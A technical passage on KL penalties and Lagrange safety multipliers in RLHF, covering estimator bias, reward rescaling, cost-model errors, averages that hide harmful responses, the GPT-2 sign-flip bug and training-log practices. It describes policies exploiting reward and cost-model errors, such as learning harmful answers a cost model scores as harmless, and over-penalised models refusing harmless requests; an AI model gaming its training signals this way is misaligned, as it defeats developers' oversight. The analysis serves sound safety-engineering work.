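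TRL's formula subtracts β × KL from the original reward, so negative drift raises the reward. With β = 0.1, the policy in the example receives a bonus of 0.44 for moving probability to tokens it cannot use. Hugging Face warns that this can be much easier to learn than the task, and recommends turning off top-k sampling, nucleus sampling (a similar restriction) and the minimum length.

Switching to k3 makes the estimate non-negative, but it is still wrong. In the example, k3 gives 0.018 nats per token, while the true drift is 0.092. According to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page in the documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy whose probabilities the program uses. For other tokens, the result is still non-negative but doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

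Temperature can cause the same kind of mismatch. *Safe RLHF* generated its training responses with a repetition penalty and a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If a program sampled the yes-or-no policy at that temperature but scored it at a temperature of 1, it would choose "yes" about 86% of the time instead of 90%. Average k1 would then be 0.28 nats instead of 0.37, so the drift would look 23% smaller than it is.

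An adaptive controller makes negative drift more damaging in one respect. Ziegler and colleagues' rule cuts β by 2% per update whenever drift is far below the target. After 200 such updates, β is 0.98²⁰⁰ of its starting value, or 1.8%. A coefficient that began at 0.1 is then below 0.002, and almost nothing keeps the policy near the reference model. If someone corrected the sampling at that point, β would need about 204 updates at the maximum rate to recover.

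The shrinking coefficient also reduces the bonus for negative drift, so the controller gradually removes the incentive to exploit the error. That incentive would remain with a fixed β. But the controller also removes the protection against real drift, so the policy becomes freer to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

DeepSeek's researchers use restricted sampling because it keeps very improbable tokens out of training. To handle the mismatch, their software records which tokens the sampler excluded at each step and excludes the same ones when it calculates the current policy's probabilities. A KL estimate would be consistent only if the same tokens were also excluded when calculating the reference model's probabilities.

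### Reward scale and the effective coefficient

A penalty's strength depends on the size of the reward, which many programs rescale. If a program divides the reward by its standard deviation σ, training maximises

reward/σ − β × KL = (1/σ) × (reward − β × σ × KL)

The factor 1/σ scales the whole objective, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. In the original reward units, the effective coefficient is therefore β × σ. With a logged β of 0.05, the effective coefficient is 0.2 if the raw rewards have a standard deviation of 4, and 0.025 if their standard deviation is 0.5.

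GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt. It subtracts the average reward for that prompt's group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, but it doesn't divide the KL penalty by σ. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, σ is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The table shows the effect for a logged KL coefficient, β, of 0.04.

| Pass rate | σ | Effective coefficient |
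|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14 | 0.0056 |

The penalty is about 3.6 times as strong at a pass rate of 50% as at 2%, although the logged coefficient is 0.04 in both cases. As a prompt's pass rate climbs from 2% to 98% during training, the effective coefficient rises by a factor of 3.6 and then falls back. Yao and colleagues show that the normalised reward term increases 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the pass rate, instead of p, so the rescaling changes the objective as well as the size of the updates.

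These figures assume groups large enough to measure σ accurately. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation for a group of G answers with k correct ones as √(k × (G − k))/G. For a group of eight, this is either zero or at least 0.33. At a pass rate of 2%, about 85% of such groups contain no correct answer. In those groups, the reward has no effect and the KL penalty acts alone. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the effective coefficient at a 50% pass rate is only about 1.4 times its value at 2%. Group size therefore also affects the strength of a given β.

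This rescaling complicates the advice to put the KL penalty in the reward. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct. Their rewards differ only by β × KL, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so a coefficient of 0.001 would have the same effect on that group as a coefficient of 1. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed when they put the penalty in the reward before normalising. They recommend calculating the normalised advantage from the original reward and subtracting the penalty afterwards.

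Shah and colleagues' good results with k1 in the reward don't contradict this, because their main experiments used a method that subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *What Broke &amp; Why* gives the same advice for GRPO, where following it seems risky unless the program adds the penalty after normalising.

Other ways of scaling make β easier to interpret. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares GRPO's usual method with dividing by a single standard deviation for all prompts. The single standard deviation makes the effective coefficient the same for every prompt in a batch, though it can still change during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the average reward without dividing, which keeps β in the original units.

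Resetting the reference model also makes the effective penalty coefficient differ from the logged one, because in theory a reset acts like a lower β. Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model's score matched this prediction, but true quality did not.

A controller with a KL target partly corrects for reward scale, because it raises or lowers the penalty coefficient β until the average drift matches the target. If the rewards double, it can double β. But it sets a single β based on the average drift, so it can't remove the differences between prompts.

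### Errors in a learned cost model

A language model's safety multiplier is only as reliable as the cost model used to adjust it. *Safe RLHF* tested its cost models on human-labelled answers in each of its three rounds.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying answers as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Ranking two answers by harmfulness | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

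The classification error rate rose from about 4% to 15%, probably because the researchers added red-teaming prompts in the second round, which produced less obvious cases. They tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 at the same time.

The two tests matter for different parts of training. At a given λ, the policy learns from differences in cost between answers, so ranking errors can push it in the wrong direction. λ itself depends on the average cost relative to the limit, so an error in the overall cost level makes λ too high or too low. *Safe RLHF* also tried using the output of a safety classifier not trained on rankings as the cost. This reduced harm much less than the full cost model did.

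If the cost model scores every answer 1 point too low and the limit is −3, the multiplier stops rising once the measured average reaches −3, although the true average is only −2. If the scores are 1 point too high, the multiplier keeps rising until the true average is −4, which may make the model refuse harmless requests. If no policy can reach −4, the multiplier rises until it reaches a ceiling or the penalty outweighs the reward. A constant bias therefore acts as an unannounced change to the limit. A better update rule, such as PID control, can't correct the bias because it also acts on the measured cost.

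The accuracy figures don't give the size or direction of this bias. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a classifier that is 85% accurate on both harmful and harmless answers flags 85 harmful ones and 135 harmless ones, so harm looks more than twice as common as it is. But a classifier that misses all 100 harmful answers and flags 50 harmless ones is also 85% accurate, and it makes harm look half as common as it is. *Safe RLHF* limits the average score instead of the share of flagged answers, so these counts don't translate directly into λ, but the same ambiguity applies because errors in opposite directions can cancel or one kind can dominate.

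The false alarms that led Pandit and colleagues to replace this cost model suggest a bias towards caution.

Training can also create a bias that was absent at the start. The policy can avoid the penalty by finding harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, and a higher λ strengthens the incentive to do so. If the policy finds such answers, the measured cost falls and the controller lowers λ, which weakens the penalty on answers that the cost model correctly scores as harmful. This resembles over-optimisation of a reward model, except that the error also lowers the coefficient meant to limit harm.

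*Safe RLHF* partly guards against this by collecting new labels and training a new cost model in each round, which can correct errors that the policy exploited in the previous round. Within a round, however, the cost model stays fixed while the policy changes, so it may become less accurate by the end. To check, developers would have to get people to label the policy's answers during training and compare the average human judgment with the cost that the controller uses.

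## How a violated constraint can go unnoticed

A model can break a safety requirement even when the controller measures cost correctly. An average can hide a minority of very harmful responses, and the last version of a policy can be worse than the average version. A multiplier can hit its ceiling or rise too slowly, and a programming error can reverse what training rewards. Some of these failures don't show up in the average cost or the multiplier λ, the two values that a safety controller works with.

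### Averages that hide harmful responses

Suppose a cost model gives 95% of a language model's responses a score of −1 and the other 5% a score of 10, and the limit on the average is 0. The average is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45, so the constraint counts as met. With a step size of 0.1, the plain rule lowers λ by 0.045 per update, so λ falls from 1 to zero in about 22 updates. One response in 20 is seriously harmful, but the log would look the same if every response scored −0.45.

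A limit on the average also creates no particular incentive to fix the harmful responses. Lowering the safe responses' scores from −1 to −1.5 reduces the average by 0.475, exactly as much as lowering the harmful responses' scores from 10 to 0.5. If making safe responses slightly safer sacrifices less reward, training will tend to do that instead.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces each response's cost with max(0, cost) before averaging. A safe response then counts as zero, however safe it is, and can't offset a harmful one. In the example, the new average is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and it reaches zero only when every response is within the limit.

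RePO sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses, then trains on reward alone for the safe ones and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for the unsafe ones. CS-RLHF, from Pandit and colleagues, also penalises only violations. But it applies its penalty to the average of a small batch, so safe responses can still offset a harmful one in the same batch.

RePO's λ rises by the step size times the average of max(0, cost). Since that average is never negative, λ can never fall. Peng and colleagues therefore don't regard it as a true Lagrange multiplier. Paternain and colleagues' theorem on the zero duality gap requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. RePO's constraint can't meet this condition, because no policy can push an average of max(0, cost) below zero.

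A comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF used two models and a cost limit of 0. The cost model scored responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o judged responses to a mostly different set, written to test for harm.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Responses GPT-4o rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
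| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF training, the Llama model's average cost was almost seven points below the limit, but 23% of its responses exceeded the limit. A stricter limit might not have exposed the problem, because the model's average would also have met the limit of −3 that the original *Safe RLHF* paper used in later rounds.

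The training records show the same pattern. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training it with Safe RLHF did not make it safer. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

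RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the new penalty alone. On Llama, RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and multiplied the reward term by 0.05 while leaving the cost term at full size. The paper lists no such scaling for Safe RLHF. These choices may explain part of RePO's advantage. The finding about Safe RLHF doesn't depend on them, because it concerns the gap between one model's average and its individual responses.

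### The same problem in simulated robots

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports percentiles of cost as well as averages, which few papers on safety multipliers do. In one of its tasks, Car Goal, a wheeled robot starts at a random position and has to reach a goal near an unsafe area. It incurs a cost for every step it spends inside the area. All the methods below use the same learning algorithm, TRPO, with five seeds each.

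| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Plain multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier on the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Sootla and colleagues state a limit of 20 only for a second robot, Point. The limit for Car was probably also about 20, because they set each limit at the average cost of a policy trained without a constraint, which was 19.9 for Car. With the PID multiplier, the average cost was well below this limit, but at least a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 48 or more, and at least one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more, over four times the limit.

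By this standard, even the policy with no constraint was within the limit. Little would have kept a multiplier above zero, so the results are better evidence about average limits than about PID control. The figures also come from episodes during training, when the policy was still changing, and the difference between 83 and 68 may not be meaningful. The figures do show that a controller can lower the mean without shortening the tail.

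The tail can result from what the policy has learned as well as from chance. Sootla and colleagues built a double-pendulum task with no randomness after the start. Policies trained with a limit on average cost incurred high costs from some starting positions in return for better performance, and offset them with low costs from others. A single λ gives cost the same weight everywhere, so training allows high costs wherever they earn the most reward.

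Sauté removes the multiplier. It gives the policy an extra input, the share of the cost allowance that remains in the current episode. The share starts at 1 and falls by cost/limit at each step. If the limit is 20 and each step in the unsafe area has a cost of 1, 15 such steps leave a quarter of the allowance. Once the share drops below zero, the program replaces the reward for every remaining step with a fixed penalty. The policy can therefore take more risk while it has allowance left and less when the allowance is nearly gone.

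With an infinite penalty, the best policy would never exceed the limit in any episode, if such a policy exists. Real runs have to use a finite penalty, and a few of Sauté's test episodes still exceeded the limit. Sauté's average return on Car Goal was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the PID multiplier, a small difference given the spread. Sootla and colleagues tuned Sauté for this task but left the plain multiplier at its default settings, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

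One compromise is to limit the average cost of only the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk. On Car Goal, this cut the mean cost to 1.0, but the 99th percentile was still 39. A developer who needs every episode to be safe therefore can't rely on this average either.

### Guarantees for the average policy

Many proofs about primal-dual training concern the average of all the policies that a run passes through, but a developer releases only one. In the earlier example of the plain update, the cost cycled between 20 and 30 around a limit of 25. The average over a full cycle is 25, which satisfies the constraint, but about half of the checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) exceed the limit. If the developer plots a moving average as long as the cycle, the cost appears as a flat line at the limit. The developer could still detect the problem from the multiplier, which swings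 between 0.4 and 3.6.

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a recent example of such a guarantee. Their method trains directly on people's judgments, without a reward model or a cost model. They require a minimum level of safety and prove that the shortfall, calculated from the average safety of all T policies, is at most a constant times

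1/√T + an error from having few evaluators + an error from cutting interactions short

After 10,000 policies, the first term is 0.01. But the proof calculates the shortfall from the average over all the policies, so good policies can compensate for bad ones, much as safe responses can for harmful ones. If half the policies fall short of the requirement by 1 and half exceed it by 1, the calculated shortfall is zero. The result therefore puts no useful limit on the last policy's shortfall. A developer could make the guarantee apply by keeping every checkpoint and choosing one at random for each user, but some users would then get an unsafe one.

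### Guarantees for the last policy

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove a result about the final policy instead. They first explain why plain updates can fail. Let x and y be the distances of the policy and the multiplier from their correct values, and suppose that each update subtracts 0.1 × y from x and adds 0.1 × x to y. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair circles the solution, and each update multiplies its distance from the solution by √1.01, so after 100 updates it is 64% farther away than at the start. With smaller steps, the pair stays close to a circle, and its average position is near the solution even though no single position is.

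A KL penalty doesn't necessarily stop this circling, even though it gives each value of λ a single best policy. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with one prompt and two possible responses. The first response earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, but the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the one that training starts from. The plain method still kept oscillating with β = 0.05 and large steps.

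Their optimistic method makes a provisional update to the policy and the multiplier, then uses these provisional values to calculate the real update. For language models they simplify this and adjust only the multiplier's update, replacing the current gradient with

2 × current gradient − previous gradient

If the gradient falls from 5 to 3 as a violation shrinks, the update uses 1 instead of 3, so the multiplier's growth slows before it overshoots. Over a run, these updates sum to the accumulated gradients plus the latest one. This is proportional-integral control with equal gains, applied to ln λ, so the method is closely related to the controllers that Stooke and colleagues and Ramirez and colleagues used to damp oscillations.

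The theorem's main assumptions are that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. If the program can also set each response's probability freely and solve each step exactly, the distance from the best policy and multiplier shrinks geometrically.

A neural network can't set each probability freely. For this case, Li and colleagues also assume that small changes in the network's parameters cause small changes in log-probabilities, and that the errors in each update are bounded. The last policy then converges only to a neighbourhood of the best one. The size of this neighbourhood depends partly on the minimum probability, which is tiny for a long response, so the guarantee may be weak for real language models. This matters for safety because, when a constraint restricts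 the policy, the best policy lies exactly at the limit, and a policy close to it may violate the constraint.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the plain version ended up less safe. But they chose settings to make the plain version unstable, including a multiplier step size of 0.5, compared with 0.01 in the first round of *Safe RLHF*. The experiment is good evidence that the optimistic update tolerates poor settings, but it doesn't show that well-tuned runs usually end with an unsafe policy.

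Even a perfect guarantee for the last policy would apply to the average cost over prompts, so safe responses could still mask harmful ones. Each trained model would also still need testing, since runs with different seeds can end on different sides of a limit, as Spoor and colleagues showed.

### Multipliers at their ceiling

A multiplier stuck at its ceiling acts as a fixed penalty, but on a graph it can look like one that has settled at the right value. The average cost shows the difference, because it stays above the limit when the multiplier is stuck. OmniSafe's version of PPO logs the multiplier, so a user who adds the optional ceiling can see when the multiplier reaches it.

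The risk depends on how a developer chose the ceiling on λ. Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 80 when they trained Llama with either Safe RLHF or RePO, and between 1 and 15 when they trained Alpaca with RePO.

RePO needs a ceiling because its λ only rises. Alpaca's average cost before training was 6.24, so the average of max(0, cost) was at least 6.24. With the published step size of 0.1, λ would rise by at least 0.62 per update at first, and would reach 15 within about 23 updates if the model didn't improve. Peng and colleagues argue, correctly in theory, that the exact value of λ stops mattering once every response is safe. But once λ reaches its ceiling, it stays there whether or not the model later becomes safe, so we can't tell from λ whether the model became safe.

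Liu and colleagues calculate their ceiling from the problem itself, as 2/((1 − γ) × ξ), where γ is the discount factor and ξ is the margin by which some known policy satisfies the constraint. With γ = 0.9, the ceiling is 40 for a margin of 0.5 and 400 for a margin of 0.05. If the margin is accurate, the ceiling is always high enough to include the correct multiplier, but a developer has to know the margin in advance. Overestimating it could make the ceiling too low.

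In Chittepu and colleagues' search on Llama-3.2-3B, a slightly stricter limit raised the required λ from 1.66 to 17.37, so a ceiling of 10 would have been high enough for the looser limit but too low for the stricter one. This kind of failure is a possibility inferred from how the rules work. In Ji and colleagues' experiment with image-processing models, λ eventually came back down from its ceiling.

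### Late responses to new data

A multiplier falls while a model complies easily, so it will be low if the training data become harder. Suppose λ has dropped to zero and new prompts push the cost 5 above the limit. With a step size of 0.035, λ takes about 12 updates to reach 2 under the plain rule, or about 57 if the software uses Adam. Until then, the penalty is too weak, and a run that ends during the delay produces a model that violates the constraint.

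The logarithmic rule in *Safe RLHF* can take far longer, because small multipliers recover slowly. The floor of 1 that Peng and colleagues used would prevent most of this delay. But the penalty then never disappears, so training keeps making the model more cautious after it has met the limit. This may be why their Llama model trained with Safe RLHF ended almost seven points below the limit.

A late response is easy to miss in a summary of the whole run. If the average cost is −1 for 900 updates and 2 for the last 100, the average for the run is −0.7, even though the final model is well over the limit of 0. A plot of the cost over time would show the jump. A multiplier λ close to zero is an earlier warning that the controller would react slowly to harder data. Like the low ceiling, this failure follows from the update rules but is not a documented incident.

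### The sign-flip bug

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the best-known real failure, which did not involve a safety multiplier. Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to write positive continuations of stories, and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising the code. Training then favoured the text people liked least.

Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model stayed close to natural language. OpenAI doesn't give the formula. If both terms had changed sign in reward − β × KL, training would have rewarded drift and the text would have become incoherent. Probably, one error reversed the whole expression and a second reversal turned the KL term back into a penalty. Training would then have maximised −reward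 − β × KL.

The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that kind of text, even when the story opened innocently. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

The KL divergence and its coefficient β would probably have looked normal, because the penalty was doing its job. The value that training maximised would have risen, as it does in a successful run. Other measurements would have exposed the error:

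- **The reward model's original score**, recorded before any change of sign. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled it so that the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, and a steady fall of several points would have been hard to overlook.
- **Human comparisons with the starting model.** Labellers preferred the correctly trained sentiment model 88% of the time. For the faulty model, the figure would have been close to zero.
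- **A few samples of the text**, which would have been enough by themselves.

Labellers may have seen such samples during the run, since labels usually came back within about 30 minutes of the model producing a text. OpenAI suggests that labellers could have prevented the outcome if they had been able to stop training, and compares that ability to the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory halt the production line.

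A similar mistake with a safety constraint could be harder to notice. A positive score means harmful in some programs and safe in others, so developers sometimes have to reverse a cost model's output, as Li and colleagues did with the one from *Safe RLHF*. If someone reversed it by mistake, Alpaca's initial average cost of 6.24 would become −6.24, the constraint would seem to hold from the first batch, and λ would fall towards zero. Until λ reached zero, the penalty term would reward harmful answers, yet the average cost and λ would both look ideal. An untrained model passing so easily would be a warning sign, and scoring a few answers already known to be harmful would confirm the error.

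### What a direct test catches

Developers could catch most of these failures without any record of the coefficients by testing the exact model they plan to release on held-out prompts and counting the responses that exceed the limit. Peng and colleagues used this test to find that 23% of responses from an apparently compliant model were over the limit. It would also catch failures caused by an unlucky checkpoint or by a multiplier that stayed too low or reacted late, because it measures the model's responses rather than how the model was trained.

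A test can miss a violation if it measures the wrong quantity. HC-RLHF, another method from Chittepu and colleagues, runs a careful statistical test before release, but only on the average cost. In the example where 5% of responses score 10, a test with 4,000 prompts would give an upper confidence bound of about −0.40, and the model would pass.

A violated constraint can go unnoticed if the test is too small. If 5% of responses exceed the limit, a test of 100 prompts has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 does, the same test will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 prompts. A rate of one in 1,000 could still matter for a model that answers millions of questions.

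Finally, the test needs a judge that doesn't make the same mistakes as the controller. If the cost score were reversed, or the policy had learned to exploit the cost model, harmful answers would pass a test that used the same score as easily as they passed in training. Human labels or an independent model can catch both problems. Changing the judge and the prompts together can make a large difference to the result. When Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the Llama model's answers after Safe RLHF, it rated only 46% safe, while the cost model had put 77% within the limit on a different set of prompts.

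A log of the penalty coefficient λ is more useful for finding the cause after a model fails. If λ was at its ceiling, the developer can try a higher ceiling. If λ was swinging widely, another checkpoint may pass, and more damping may help the next run. If λ had settled near zero while the average cost was within the limit, a better controller won't help, because the limit allows the harmful responses.

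## Logging and reporting coefficient trajectories

A developer can log a coefficient's values for its own engineers, disclose them to an auditor or regulator, or publish them. Logging requires almost no resources. Disclosure takes staff time and requires the developer to trust the recipient with confidential files. Publication also gives the information to competitors. The developer can only disclose or publish values that were logged.

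Logging coefficient trajectories takes little storage. Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 processor core-hours for their 2,480 robot runs, or about 23 per run. Each run had roughly 1,750 batches, so recording ten numbers per batch would produce 17,500 numbers per run, which take up less space than a typical photograph.

### A minimal log

A log that can expose the failures described so far needs six kinds of entry.

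| Entry | What to record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the limit or level, its units and any schedule | a relaxed limit |
| Measured value | the average, the spread and a tail figure, such as the share of responses over the limit | harmful responses behind a good average |
| Coefficient | its value after every update | oscillation or a slow response |
| Bounds | the floor, the ceiling and the number of updates spent at each | a stuck coefficient |
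| Reward scale | the standard deviation of the raw reward, and any rescaling or clipping | a penalty whose real strength has changed |
| Manual changes | every edit, restart, change of data or reset of the reference model | jumps that the controller didn't cause |

Units are easy to leave out when reporting KL values. The default KL target in verl, an open-source library for training language models, is 0.1. Verl's Chinese-language guide to settings and metrics, *训练配置参数与指标说明* (2026), describes the logged value only as a mean KL, without specifying whether the mean is per token or per response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats, so the two readings differ by a factor of 1,000.

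Reports should also give a tail figure, such as the maximum, alongside the average. The documentation for OmniSafe's logger gives a sample printout with a mean episode cost of 23.93, a minimum of 22.38 and a maximum of 25.48. If the limit were 25, the mean would be within it, and only the maximum would show that at least one value exceeded it.

The log should also state the exact formula that uses the coefficient. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ in one formula but not in another, so the same λ could correspond to two different weights on reward.

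The record of manual changes should include restarts because they can change a coefficient unintentionally. In *PPO cur_kl_coeff is not restored*, a forum thread about the reinforcement-learning library RLlib, a user reported that resuming an interrupted run reset the KL coefficient to its initial value. Someone replied that the library should restore the coefficient, and the user filed a bug report. If Ziegler and colleagues' controller had raised β from 0.1 to 0.4 before such a restart, β would need at least 70 updates to climb back, and drift could grow in the meantime. The controller in RL4LMs, a library for training language models, can save its target and current coefficient so that a resumed run keeps both.

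### Reading an invented log

The following log is invented. A developer trains a language model on reward − λ × cost, without a KL penalty. The limit on the average cost is 0, λ has a ceiling of 5, and the plain rule updates it with a step size of 0.01. After update 500, an engineer replaces the reward model and records the change.

| Updates | Average cost | Responses over the limit | λ at the end | Updates at the ceiling | Standard deviation of the reward |
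|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401–500 | 0.0 | 12% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 501–600 | 2.0 | 31% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 601–700 | 1.5 | 27% | 5.0 | 33 | 4.0 |
| 701–800 | 1.2 | 24% | 5.0 | 100 | 4.0 |

λ spent the last 100 updates at its ceiling of 5, and the average cost is still above the limit. Without the ceiling, λ would have risen by another 1.2 over that period, but someone who saw only λ might think it had settled.

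λ had to rise because scores from the new reward model vary four times as much as before, as the last column shows, so each unit of cost counts for less against the reward. Dividing λ by the standard deviation of the scores gives the penalty's relative strength, which was 2.0 before the change, 0.5 immediately after it and 1.25 once λ reached the ceiling. λ would have to reach 8 to restore the original strength.

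The developer could raise the ceiling above 8, or divide the new rewards by 4 and return λ to about 2. Without the reward-scale column, the developer might conclude from the same figures that the prompts had become harder or the model more dangerous, and waste time searching the training data for the cause.

The standard deviation could also have grown because the model's answers became more varied. To check, the developer can score the same set of old answers with both reward models. If the new reward model's scores still vary four times as much as the old one's, the difference comes from the reward model.

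A second invented log shows an unreachable target. Ziegler and colleagues' controller starts from β = 0.1 with a target drift of 6 nats, and the developer has added a floor of 0.001.

| Update | KL divergence (nats) | β | Updates at the floor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 200 | 3.8 | 0.0018 | 0 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 0.001 | 72 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 0.001 | 172 |

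At update 100, nothing is obviously wrong, because β normally falls while the policy is still moving towards the target. Between updates 200 and 400, however, β fell by more than 40% and the drift grew by only 0.1 nats, although a lower coefficient should let the model stray further, according to PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*. Something other than the penalty is keeping the drift at 3.9 nats.

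The policy may have gained all the reward it can, in which case the reward will be high and flat. It may have stopped learning too early, which is more likely if its entropy is near zero and its reward is mediocre. Or the KL measurement may be wrong, which the developer can test by repeating it on responses sampled without restrictions such as top-k.

If the measurement is right, the model stays within 6 nats, but not because of the controller. The run is close to one with no KL penalty. If new data later pushed the drift above the target, β would need about 233 updates to climb from 0.001 back to 0.1. A target below 3.9 nats would make the penalty active again.

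### What training libraries record

Popular libraries record parts of the minimal log by default but omit important entries. TRL's GRPO trainer sets β to 0 by default, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* justifies this by citing several studies in which the KL term proved unnecessary. The trainer logs the KL divergence only if β is nonzero, so the default log has no measure of drift in runs where no penalty limits it.

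The trainer logs entropy and the mean and standard deviation of the reward. That standard deviation covers the whole batch, whereas GRPO by default divides rewards by the standard deviation within each prompt's group of answers. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, but every group has a standard deviation of zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward. The batch standard deviation is also 0.5 if the model solves every prompt half the time. The trainer also logs the share of samples whose group has no spread in reward, which distinguishes the two cases.

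In verl, both ways of applying a KL penalty are off by default. When a user turns one on, verl logs the measured KL and the coefficient. It logs entropy only if the user requests it or sets a nonzero entropy coefficient. It always logs `ppo_kl`, which measures the distance from the previous policy rather than from the reference model. Many small updates can add up to a large drift from the starting point, which a reader who sees only a small `ppo_kl` could easily miss.

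A developer could measure unlogged drift later from saved checkpoints, but verl saves none by default. A developer who saves only the final model can measure the total drift but not when it happened.

OpenRLHF, another language-model library, applies a KL penalty by default with a coefficient of 0.01. According to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the coefficient adapts only if the user sets a target, and setting the coefficient to 0 removes the reference model. The guide lists KL, entropy and reward statistics among the training metrics, but not the coefficient.

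OpenRLHF can also rescale rewards by a running mean and standard deviation, and by default it clips raw rewards to between −10 and 10. Both affect the real strength of the penalty, and running normalisation can change the scale throughout a run without anyone editing a setting. These changes are easy to record because a custom reward function can return extra values for the log, which could also include the share of responses over a safety limit.

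OmniSafe, which is for control tasks, logs the multiplier λ in its Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. Its *Base On-policy Algorithms* describes the standard cost entry as an average, which the source code calculates over a window of 50. The logger can add a minimum and maximum, but this option is off by default, so the standard log can hide a few episodes with very high costs.

| Library | KL penalty by default | Constrained quantity in the log | Coefficient in the log |
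|---|---|---|---|
| TRL (GRPO) | off | KL, if β is nonzero | not listed |
| verl | off | KL, if the penalty is on | yes, if the penalty is on |
| OpenRLHF | on, 0.01 | KL | not listed |
| OmniSafe (PPO and TRPO with a multiplier) | not applicable | average cost | yes |

TRL's log omits β, but this is not a serious problem because β is fixed and the configuration file records it. The omission would matter more in OpenRLHF when a user sets a KL target, because β then changes during training and the configuration file contains only its starting value.

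OmniSafe also includes CRPO, an algorithm without a multiplier. CRPO trains on reward while the measured cost is within the limit and on cost otherwise, and it logs how many updates of each kind it has made. If 700 of 1,000 updates were for cost, the measured cost was over the limit for 70% of all updates. An average multiplier doesn't show how often the limit was exceeded.

Other control libraries show that fuller logs are practical. The PPO implementation in Ray's RLlib logs the current KL and entropy coefficients. *TensorBoard Metrics*, from the aerospace control library TensorAeroSpace, lists SAC's current entropy temperature and the average log-probability of its actions, which is the negative of the estimated entropy. For PPO, it lists the 10th and 90th percentiles of episode reward. Similar percentiles for cost would capture much of what an average misses.

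### What developers publish

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published training logs from open-instruct, its training code. They include the OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert uses as an example, with its KL divergence from the reference model logged even though β was 0. Outsiders can therefore check how the model drifted during training, which they could not do with the default logs from TRL or verl.

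Technical reports on open-weight models usually give settings instead of logs. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025) gives a KL coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, and states that the researchers replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The replacement interval is as important as the coefficient, because each reset allows the policy to move further from the original model. The reports on TMax and GLM-5 also state whether a KL penalty applied, though the GLM-5 report does so for only one stage.

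Other settings are harder to find. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a configuration for reproducing Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO. It cites a section of the original paper for the clipping range, but a comment in a GitHub discussion for the KL coefficient of 0. A reader with only the paper might not find that comment.

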